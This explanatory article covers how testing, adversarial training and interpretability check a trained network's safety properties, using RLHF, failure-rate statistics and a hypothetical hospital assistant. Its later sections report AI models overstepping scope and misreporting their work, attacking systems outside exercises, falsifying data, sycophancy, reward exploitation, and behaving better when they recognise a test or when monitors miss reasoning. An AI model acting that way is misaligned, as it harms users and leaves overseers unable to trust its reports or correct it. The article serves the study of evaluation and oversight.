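# Checking That a Trained Network Satisfies a Safety Property: Testing, Adversarial Training and Interpretability

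## Safety properties learned from human feedback, and what it means to check them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters, often billions of them. A training procedure adjusts these parameters until the outputs look right, so no programmer writes the rules the network follows. The language models behind chat assistants are neural networks, and their developers want them to have safety properties, which are statements about behaviour that should hold for all inputs, or for all but a stated fraction of them. An example is "The assistant never recommends a dangerous dose." Nobody knows how to write such a statement into the parameters, so developers collect human judgements of example behaviour and train the network on those. Someone then has to check whether the network learned the property or only something that coincided with it on the examples.

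Four methods exist for checking whether a trained network satisfies a safety property. Testing runs the network on a sample of inputs and counts the failures. Adversarial training searches for inputs that cause failures and trains the network on those it finds. Interpretability studies the network's internal computation. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that no failure exists, which so far works only for sufficiently small networks.

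In a hypothetical example, a hospital trains an assistant to answer patients' questions about medicines, including a painkiller with a daily limit of 40 milligrams for most adults and 20 for people with poor kidney function. The assistant is the policy, the main network that produces the answers. A separate classifier, the gate, reads each question together with the draft answer and either releases the answer to the patient or blocks it. The hospital wants both the policy and the gate to ensure that no patient is recommended a dose above their own limit.

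### From human judgements to a policy

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an early version from 2017, in which people compared short stretches of an agent's behaviour in Atari games and simulated robotics. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described the version that turned GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, into the instruction-following InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers. GPT-3 first learned to imitate good answers that labellers had written for some 13,000 prompts. For each of about 33,000 further prompts, the labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers.

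From the rankings the team trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number r(x, y). Training pulls these numbers towards the human choices under a simple assumption, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by 2 has a chance of about 88%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice, averaged over all pairs. Both the probabilities and the loss depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a given prompt doesn't change them, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*. Comparisons alone therefore can't set a score above which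 an answer counts as safe.

In the last step the policy produces answers to fresh prompts (about 31,000 in the InstructGPT case), the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards higher scores. In outline, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy, π₀ is the model as it stood before this step, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two have drifted apart in the answers they give. The number β sets the price of drifting. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) uses a reward of the same form, with a candid remark that there is "no good reason" to feed in the raw score beyond precedent and simplicity.

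For the hospital's assistant, clinicians would compare draft answers about the painkiller and prefer the safer ones. The reward model would learn to give dangerous drafts low scores, and the policy would then produce fewer of them, even though nobody had given either model the figures 40 and 20 as rules.

### The same judgements in a gate

A gate usually learns from verdicts instead of comparisons. A clinician marks each question x and answer y with z = 1 (dangerous) or z = 0 (harmless), and training adjusts a score g(x, y) between 0 and 1 to minimise −[z log g + (1 − z) log(1 − g)], which is small when the score is close to the verdict. The gate blocks an answer when g(x, y) reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate, the share of dangerous answers that get through, but raises the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless answers that the gate blocks.

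*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda that predates chat assistants, proposed training a separate model to block actions. Its reason was that a policy can make up for a penalty, but not a block, by earning larger rewards later. The agenda also notes that this requires people to understand which actions can lead to unacceptable outcomes, which is more than saying which of two results they prefer.

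*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) studied reliability by using a classifier as a gate on a text generator's output. The generator read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, and the classifier rejected any continuation that introduced a new injury. Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the team left the generator unchanged and sampled sentences from it until the classifier passed one (*Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*). Any safety the system had therefore came from the classifier.

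### Why training does not settle the matter

Suppose the hospital's clinicians have labelled 10,000 answers. By chance, every answer they marked dangerous states a dose above 40 milligrams in digits and omits any advice to see a doctor, while no harmless answer does either. A gate could fit these labels perfectly with at least three different rules: blocking answers that exceed the patient's limit, blocking answers with a number above 40 before "mg", or blocking answers that don't mention a doctor. The rules give different results when the assistant tells a kidney patient to take 30 milligrams, or when it says "take five of the 10 mg tablets", but the labelled answers include neither case.

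The problem is general. If there are N possible question-and-answer pairs and n of them carry labels, then 2^(N−n) different yes-or-no functions agree with every label. Training heavily favours some of these functions, which is why networks generalise at all, but finding out which ones takes experiments. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models on the same preference data for each of several tasks, varying only the random seeds in the early and late stages of training. The 25 models performed almost equally well on held-out comparisons of the familiar kind. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different early training runs each picked the best of 16 candidate summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Near-ties must explain some of these disagreements but cannot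 explain them all, because a model's favourites also scored significantly worse with the models from other runs. The disagreement grew once a policy had trained against one of the models.

Training a policy on a learned reward adds another problem, because the policy can learn to exploit the reward's errors. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the learned reward as r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is an answer's actual acceptability and s is some feature that happened to accompany good answers in the data. If α is 0.5 and s measures how confident the tone is, a cautious correct answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0.2 gets a reward of 0.55, while a confident but dubious one with q = 0.5 and s = 0.9 gets 0.70. The policy therefore learns to write the dubious answer. In an Atari experiment that the 2018 agenda reproduces, researchers froze a reward model and trained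 a new agent against it. The learned reward rose while the actual game score collapsed.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a distribution shift, because the comparisons cover answers from an earlier model, while the optimised policy writes answers that were rare among them. It adds that high accuracy on held-out preferences can coexist with systematic failure on a subgroup of prompts. Prompts involving kidney patients would be such a subgroup.

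A held-out check, one whose results nobody uses to train the network or to choose between versions, protects against a network that has merely memorised its examples. It does not protect against wrong labels. Write T for the true verdict and L for the label. Then

Pr[f ≠ T] ≤ Pr[f ≠ L] + Pr[L ≠ T],

and a test against labels measures only the first term on the right. Say that 2% of the hospital's conversations concern kidney patients and doses between 20 and 40 milligrams, and that the clinicians, working from a guideline without the kidney limit, marked all of these harmless. A gate that copies the clinicians exactly will score 100% on held-out labels. It will be wrong in 2% of conversations, every one of them with a patient whom the drug can hurt.

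InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered high for the task, and most of their disagreements were about general quality. Specialists judging safety can agree even less. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers by language models to invented mental-health messages, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scale. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from the answers and not from the raters, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across eight criteria, below the usual minimum of 0.40 for acceptable agreement. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers bearing on hallucinations and suicide. One gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5 for stating the limits of an AI adviser, because they wanted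 an explicit reminder that the adviser was an AI. Another gave 3, 4 or 5 and accepted a referral to a professional as enough, so averaging their scores produces a standard that neither of them holds.

The study is small, with three raters and one new rubric, and it is easier to agree on a dose limit from a reference book than on the tone of a reply to a person in crisis. Still, safety classifiers such as Llama Guard also learn from human labels, and Jafari and colleagues expect them to learn the contested verdicts as if they were facts. Not every unusual label is a mistake, however. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared the rules implicit in individual annotators' labels with those of a reference set. Some annotators had marked as unsafe answers that deflected a harmful request or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, and the written guidelines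 did not clearly settle either case.

Such problems are hard to detect from summary scores. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a public preference dataset at increasing rates. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers fell by half only after 16.3% of the labels were swapped for a small model, and 32.6% for a larger one. Changes in this gap did not match changes in accuracy. With half the labels swapped, which leaves pure noise, the scores still rose with the length of the answer. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested reward models under realistic disturbances and found nearly all of them at high risk on the safety portions of two benchmarks.

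### The specification problem

Checking a property requires a way to tell whether it has been violated. A specification states the property exactly enough for a machine to do this. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) defines a specification as a relationship that must hold between a network's inputs and outputs. In its leading example, a network correctly classified a photograph of a sloth with over 99% confidence, then classified it as a race car with the same confidence after each pixel was changed by at most 0.0078. The matching specification is easy to write: for every image x′ that differs from the original photograph x by no more than 0.0078 in any pixel, the network must give x′ the same class as x. A computer can apply this specification a million times without human input.

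The hospital cannot simply write its property as dose(y) ≤ limit(x), because neither function exists. An answer may give the dose indirectly, as in "another two before bed", and the limit may depend on an illness that the patient mentioned six messages earlier or did not mention. Even an answer that recommends nothing may leave a frightened reader with the wrong number in mind. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI met a broader form of this problem. They first had labellers mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether an answer contains violent content or gives harmful advice. The property also changed between training and evaluation. Labellers prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final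 evaluation.

One response is to narrow the property until it can be written in symbols ("no answer contains a number above 40 followed by mg"), but the result is not exactly the property anyone wanted to check. Another is to train a model of the overseer, the person or group whose judgement decides, and use that model as the specification. The 2018 agenda considered this for formal proofs and noted that a proof is then only as useful as the learned specification is accurate. This approach therefore has all the same problems with labels.

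The remaining option is to have people judge each case. This keeps the check tied to the property people care about, but makes each query expensive. Ziegler told Filan that his team chose injuries in fiction because no program can decide what counts as an injury. Researchers with an automatic checker might be tempted to use it far more often than they could consult a human judge, and so develop methods that fail on the problems that matter.

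Testers and red teams (people or models who deliberately look for inputs that make a system fail) also face the specification problem. But they only have to judge whether the system behaves safely in the cases they examine, while a proof must also cover cases that nobody will ever look at.

### Four claims that a check might support

"We checked the model and it is safe" can mean very different things. Let f be the network being checked, and let V(x, f(x)) = 1 when its output on input x violates the property and 0 when it does not. For a gate, x is a question and a draft answer, and a violation occurs when the gate releases an answer it should have blocked.

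| Claim | In symbols | Method that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Pr[V(x, f(x)) = 1] < ε, for x drawn from D | Testing on a random sample from D |
| Universal | V(x, f(x)) = 0 for every x in X | Formal verification, or trying every input if X is small |
| Search | V(x, f(x)) = 0 for every x in S(f, b) | Red teaming, including the search step of adversarial training |
| Mechanism | f(x; m ← v) = h(x, v) for the x and v examined | Interpretability |

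The rate claim is that the system fails on less than a fraction ε of the deployment distribution D, meaning the inputs it meets in use, weighted by how often they occur. For the hospital, the claim might be "fewer than one answer in 100,000 exceeds the patient's limit". If the policy chooses its words partly at random, the probability is taken over answers as well as questions. The claim applies only to D. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* argues that simply rewarding acceptable behaviour alongside good performance in training gives an average-case guarantee, which lapses when deployment differs from training. A test sample drawn from last year's patients has the same weakness if this year's patients are older.

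The universal claim is that the property holds for every input in a set X, regardless of how often each occurs. X might be all images within 0.0078 of a given photograph, or all questions of fewer than 200 characters. A proof of this claim is called a certificate. It guarantees nothing about inputs outside X, so the choice of X matters as much as the proof.

In the search claim, S(f, b) stands for the inputs that a particular searcher S tries on f with a budget b of hours, queries or computing power. If ten pharmacists spend a week testing the assistant and find no dangerous answer, that result describes only their search. Treating it as evidence about the assistant requires an argument that they would probably have found a failure if there had been one. Adversarial training ends in the same kind of claim. After training on the failures, developers can say only that a further search found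 none.

The mechanism claim is about how the network produces the behaviour. Here m is some quantity inside the network, m ← v means that researchers overwrite it with the value v, and h is the output their hypothesis predicts. If they think the gate computes the ratio of the recommended dose to the patient's limit and blocks answers when it exceeds 1, then setting that internal ratio to 2 for a harmless answer should make the gate block it. This experiment could distinguish a gate that compares doses with limits from one that reacts to large numbers, even on data where the two behave identically. It does not bound how often the gate fails, and even if the researchers are right about one mechanism, there may be a second one elsewhere in the network.

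A universal claim whose X includes everything that can occur under D implies the rate claim for any ε and the search claim for any searcher who stays inside X. Neither of those claims implies the universal claim. In the interview, Filan cited an example from the paper on injuries, in which a model misbehaves only when the SHA-256 hash of its input, a random-looking string of bits computed from the text, begins with 80 zeros. A random input meets this condition about once in 10²⁴ times. Neither sampling nor brute-force search would find such an input, though someone who inspected the parameters might notice the condition. The paper supposes that such an input could still arise in a large deployment, but at those odds it is more likely that someone would construct one on purpose. For this model, the rate claim holds at any practical ε and the search claim holds for nearly every searcher, but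 the universal claim is false.

### Refuting a property and establishing it

A single dangerous answer disproves the claim that a model never gives one, but safe answers prove it only if they cover every input in X. Kohli and colleagues point out that searching for counterexamples often leads people to overestimate how well a model meets its specification, since a search that finds none may simply have been too weak. For example, many image classifiers that looked robust under weak attacks turned out to have essentially 0% accuracy when the same classifiers were tested with stronger ones.

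The DeepMind proof method that the same article describes is sound but incomplete. When it produces a bound, no violation exists, but it sometimes fails to produce one for a property that is true. So neither a failed proof nor a failed search for violations settles whether the property holds.

The asymmetry between refuting and supporting a claim is weaker for claims about failure rates. A single failure does not refute the claim that a network fails in fewer than one in 100,000 cases, and a long enough run of random trials without a failure supports it, more strongly the longer the run. A claim about the network's internal mechanism is easy to undermine, because it is enough to find one internal value that, when overwritten, has a different effect from the one predicted. Experiments that match the predictions add support slowly, and only for the part of the network that the hypothesis describes.

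Even refuting a safety claim requires agreement about V. If a red team presents a counterexample and two psychiatrists cannot agree whether the answer was harmful, they are disagreeing about the specification rather than the network.

### Malign and benign failures

In February 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), published a post about worst-case behaviour that distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a benign failure, a system performs badly because it meets a situation it cannot handle. In a malign failure, it competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. Christiano thought it was neither necessary nor possible to rule out benign failures in the worst case. He thought malign failures were less likely, and perhaps avoidable even in the worst case.

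The hospital's assistant fails benignly if it misreads "2.0 mg" as "20 mg". It would fail malignly if training had taught it to keep patients coming back, and it recommended whatever dose did so, except in conversations that looked as if a clinician might review them. V equals 1 in both cases, and a single transcript may not show which kind of failure occurred. Misreadings occur wherever the text is awkward, in tests as much as in use, but malign failures could be rare in the places where people look. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, therefore matters for every claim based on observed behaviour.

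Ziegler told Filan that the two measurements in his study relate "very loosely" to this worry. A system with a hidden aim could wait for a clear sign that it was out of training before misbehaving, and the difficulty of finding adversarial examples is a rough gauge of that danger. Or it could misbehave at random, so rarely that it would probably not fail in training but probably would at some point in a much longer deployment. The miss rate on ordinary inputs helps gauge this second danger, provided the sample is large enough.

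Christiano conceded that the distinction is not always crisp. His example is a system that predicts a person's preferences and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly off, which is an honest mistake, the search will optimize hard for something the person does not want, and incompetence ends up working systematically against human values. He hoped that the line would be sharper for systems designed to accept correction than for systems designed to find the best outcome, but called this hope highly speculative. His example closely resembles ordinary RLHF, where a reward model is a slightly wrong prediction of human preferences and training searches for a policy that satisfies it. The confident, dubious dose from the α calculation above began as an innocent correlation in the data. Whether a policy that has learned to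 exploit that correlation should be called mistaken or misdirected depends partly on how skilfully it exploits it.

### Where the grouping of methods comes from

Christiano's post divided the techniques for worst-case performance into adversarial training, verification and transparency (roughly what people now call interpretability). Earlier versions of his list also included implicit ensembles, such as Bayesian neural networks, but he grew pessimistic about them and dropped them. In November of the same year, the reward-modelling agenda listed five ways of "establishing trust" in a trained agent: careful design, testing, interpretability, formal verification and theoretical guarantees. DeepMind's March 2019 article by Kohli and colleagues has three headings: adversarial testing, robust learning and formal verification.

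The three approaches listed in 2018 and the three listed in 2019 overlap only partly. Christiano was concerned with malign failures in systems that might be smarter than their overseers, and he wanted to look inside those systems. DeepMind's group treated the problem as engineers looking for bugs, meaning any behaviour that violates the specification, and did not list interpretability as a separate approach. Their robust learning also included a method that differs from the usual adversarial training, which searches for bad inputs. This method encloses all permitted inputs in a box, passes the box through the network layer by layer, uses the result to compute a limit on the worst possible output, and trains the network to tighten that limit.

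## Testing: what a sample of behaviour can show

Testing does not change the finished network's parameters. Developers often train the network on the failures they find, but that produces a different network, which needs its own test. To test its assistant, the hospital would ask it patients' questions, have clinicians read the answers, and count those that recommend too much of the painkiller. A count of zero can easily be mistaken for stronger evidence of safety than it is.

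### What a clean run proves

Suppose the hospital draws 10,000 questions at random from those its patients ask, and the clinicians find no dangerous dose in any answer. Let p be the assistant's true failure rate, the share of all such questions on which it would recommend too much. Each test passes with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks quickly as p grows. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that would have allowed a clean run only 5% of the time:

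(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is about 3 failures in 10,000. At that rate, an assistant that answers 100 million questions would give about 30,000 dangerous answers. The test results are consistent with that number and also with zero.

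The 95% describes the testing method, which would find at least one failure in 10,000 tests at least 95% of the time if a network's failure rate were above the limit. It is not the probability that this assistant's failure rate is below the limit, which would also depend on what the hospital had reason to believe before the tests.

Under this rule, it takes many tests to establish a low failure rate. To support the claim that fewer than one answer in 100,000 exceeds the patient's limit, the hospital needs about 300,000 tests without a failure. At a minute per answer, checking them takes 5,000 hours of a clinician's time. A single failure among the 300,000 raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 in 100,000, so the tests no longer support the claim.

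The limit for the people most at risk can also be much weaker than the overall limit. If 2% of the questions come from patients with poor kidney function, about 200 of the 10,000 tests come from them, and the limit for that group is 1.5%. The limit also depends on the tests being independent. If the hospital produced its 10,000 questions by rewording 100 cases 100 times each, and the assistant treats all versions of a case alike, the hospital has in effect run 100 tests, and the limit is 3%.

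The calculation no longer holds if the hospital uses the test to pick a network. A network whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. If the hospital tests 20 such networks, each on its own 10,000 questions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A held-out check must therefore play no part in choosing between versions.

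### Forecasting failures that the sample missed

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question may get a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. Testers can therefore measure how likely a question is to draw harmful behaviour, instead of only recording a pass or a fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this likelihood, which they call the question's elicitation probability. They then used the riskiest questions in a small test to forecast how risky the riskiest questions would be in a much larger deployment.

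Let Q(n) be the level that only one question in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect that for large n

−log Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−k),

where C and k are constants to estimate from the test. In practice the team converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which turns the relation into a straight line against log n. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

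Suppose the hospital has 1,000 test questions. One in 100 of them has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous dose, and the worst has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these probabilities have exponents of −6 and −4, so going from 100 questions to 1,000 shrinks the exponent by a third. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be −2.67 for 10,000 questions and −1.78 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 questions would then produce a dangerous answer about once in 60 attempts, even though asking each of the original 1,000 questions once would almost certainly have produced none.

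To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They split these into test sets of 100 to 1,000 questions and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, then forecast the highest elicitation probability in each deployment for four models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a standard curve to all the scores and not just the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, against 34% for the tail method, and underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give developers false confidence.

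Most of these experiments tracked the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 questions and looked for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average. The team also forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05 overall, but 0.14 when no instruction in the test set had made that answer the more likely one, which is where people would most want to use the method.

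Sampling hundreds of answers to every question takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to reduce this. The researchers steer the model towards harmful answers, sample from the steered version, and weight each answer y by π(y)/q(y), where π(y) and q(y) are its probabilities under the original and steered models. A harmful answer that steering makes 1,000 times more likely therefore counts as one thousandth of an answer. Other methods use the network's weights to estimate how often rare failures occur.

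The forecasts still assume that the tail of the score distribution is smooth. If a model misbehaves only when the hash of its input begins with 80 zeros, the ten highest scores in a test will not reflect that behaviour, and the fitted line cannot predict it. The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, and both came from the same pool of questions. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the questions change, and they note that real attackers adapt their questions to the model.

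### When the tests differ from real use

The rule of three also depends on where the questions come from. If no kind of question is more than w times as common in use as it was in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most w times the failure rate in the tests, and the limit becomes 3w/n. Questions missing from the tests altogether are a bigger problem. Suppose the hospital opens a children's ward, and 1% of questions now concern children, who were absent from last year's sample. The limit after 10,000 clean tests then rises from 0.03% to about 1.03%, and running more of last year's questions can't bring it below 1%.

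Developers often deliberately test models on inputs that differ from the deployment distribution. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on a model released that September, includes many tests built from conversations that earlier models had handled badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic. Such tests find failures efficiently and help to compare models, but developers cannot apply the rule of three to the results to infer a failure rate for ordinary use.

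Tests can also give a misleadingly clean result. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that act through software tools) attacked the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to solve hacking exercises. OpenAI then built a test from the hardest of these exercises and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding infrastructure. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the July attack, told readers not to take much comfort from this. In remarks quoted by the AI news site Transformer, he said that falls from a high rate to almost zero looked like "whack-a-mole", with specific problems superficially fixed and the underlying drives left in place.

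A related test gave his objection some support. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions explicitly prohibited internet use, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI reports these results in the same system card, and six days after publication it added a warning that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

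Replaying real work can bring tests closer to actual use. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the final turn of each conversation and had Astra write a new one, while another model simulated the responses of the software tools. A monitoring model graded the results for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. It gave 34 of Astra's turns a grade of 3 or higher, for actions such as deleting cloud data without approval, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. None of Astra's turns received a 4, the grade for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate of such behaviour is about 5.5 in 100,000, but only for tasks like those of OpenAI's employees and only if the monitor detects the behaviour. OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about internal use, since outside customers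 bring different work.

### When the judge misses the failure

If the judge overlooks a share m of all failures, the tests reveal failures at a rate of p(1 − m), and the upper limit on p after a clean run rises from 3/n to 3/((1 − m)n). Overlooking half of the failures therefore doubles the limit. If the judge never recognises some type of failure, m is 1 for that type, and no number of tests can set an upper limit on its rate. The hospital's clinicians were in this position when they worked from a guideline that left out the kidney limit.

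The Codex replay has a milder form of the problem. OpenAI's monitor judged misalignment from Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. The system card reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Some of the drop from 73 serious flags to 34 could therefore be due to the monitor missing failures.

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that it had not tested for sycophancy, or trying too hard to please. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic: as well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On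 Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the update passed. Automated evaluations of its skills and behaviour generally looked good. So did A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. None of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers who talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update.

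The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The A/B tests judged the model partly by the same kind of rating, so an answer that wins approval through flattery does well in both training and testing.

The A/B tests involved real users asking their own questions, so the inputs were already close to the deployment distribution. A trial 100 times larger would have measured those users' approval more precisely, but it would still not have estimated how often the model was sycophantic. The few uneasy experts had a tiny sample and no formal measure, but they were responding to the right property. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations and committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence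 even when the quantitative results are good. The second change matters more for properties nobody has thought to measure.

### When testing stops a release

In September 2026, tests led OpenAI to withhold a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had dropped plans to release it in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* noted that it had performed worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not name. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying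 within its authorised scope and on reporting its work (quoted in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tests lay behind the decision, but showing that a model fails a requirement takes far fewer tests than showing that it meets one. If a model must overstep its authority in fewer than 1% of tasks, it takes about 300 tests with no overstepping to support the claim that it does. Overstepping in 10 of the first 100 tests is enough to reject that claim, because a model that met the requirement would do so badly in less than one in ten million sets of 100 tests.

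A result like this doesn't show what caused it. GPT-6.1 Astra had also become better at finishing difficult tasks, and Jain told the Journal that it is hard to make a model push through obstacles while keeping it within its permissions. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The decision covered only that model, and a cheaper one from the same generation came out almost at once, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*. By November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with wider monitoring and stricter filters, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

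### When the model recognises the test

The rule of three also assumes that a model fails as often in tests as in use. A network computes the same function in both settings, so any difference in its behaviour must come from a difference in its input. Test questions often differ from real ones, and may be unusually tidy, describe a company that doesn't seem real, or offer a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave. If a model detects these cues and behaves better because of them, a clean record shows only how it behaves when its input looks like a test.

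Researchers can measure this evaluation awareness by asking models to tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. For each transcript, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the person making the request already seemed to know what a good answer would look like. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The team calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen real one, a measure on which guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

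These figures show what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which no one has tested. The scores also reflect some irrelevant cues. In a separate experiment with transcripts of real use, 11.25% of the variation in scores came from which model had written the transcript, and every judge rated Claude models' transcripts the most lifelike.

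The alternative is to count how often a model's chain of thought mentions being tested. This gives a lower bound on how often the model recognises a test, since it may recognise one without saying so. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic found the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives a rate of about 9% for the later Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation. Such rates depend so heavily on the test that they are weak evidence of which model is more aware.

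Comparisons on the same test are more informative. In the Codex replay, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for strategic deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and found much higher rates in scenarios it had constructed itself. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6%.

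One of Apollo's scenarios was a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. In another 20,000 runs, where the instructions explained the harm that false data would do, Astra falsified nothing. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the falsification rate under those conditions at 1.5 in 10,000. But Apollo said that, given the model's awareness of being tested and the short time available, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

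The arithmetic supports Apollo's point. Suppose a model recognises a share a of its n tests and behaves perfectly in all of those. Only the other (1 − a)n tests are evidence of how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, so the limit becomes 3/((1 − a)n). If Astra had recognised half of the 20,000 clean runs, the limit would double to 3 in 10,000. If it had recognised 99% of them, only 200 informative runs would remain, and the limit would be 1.5%. Nobody knows the true share. Transformer points out that Astra puts less of its thinking into words than earlier models did, so the rates in its written reasoning may understate its awareness by more than theirs did. Even the corrected limit is too low if the tests that a model fails to recognise are the ones that offer little opportunity to misbehave.

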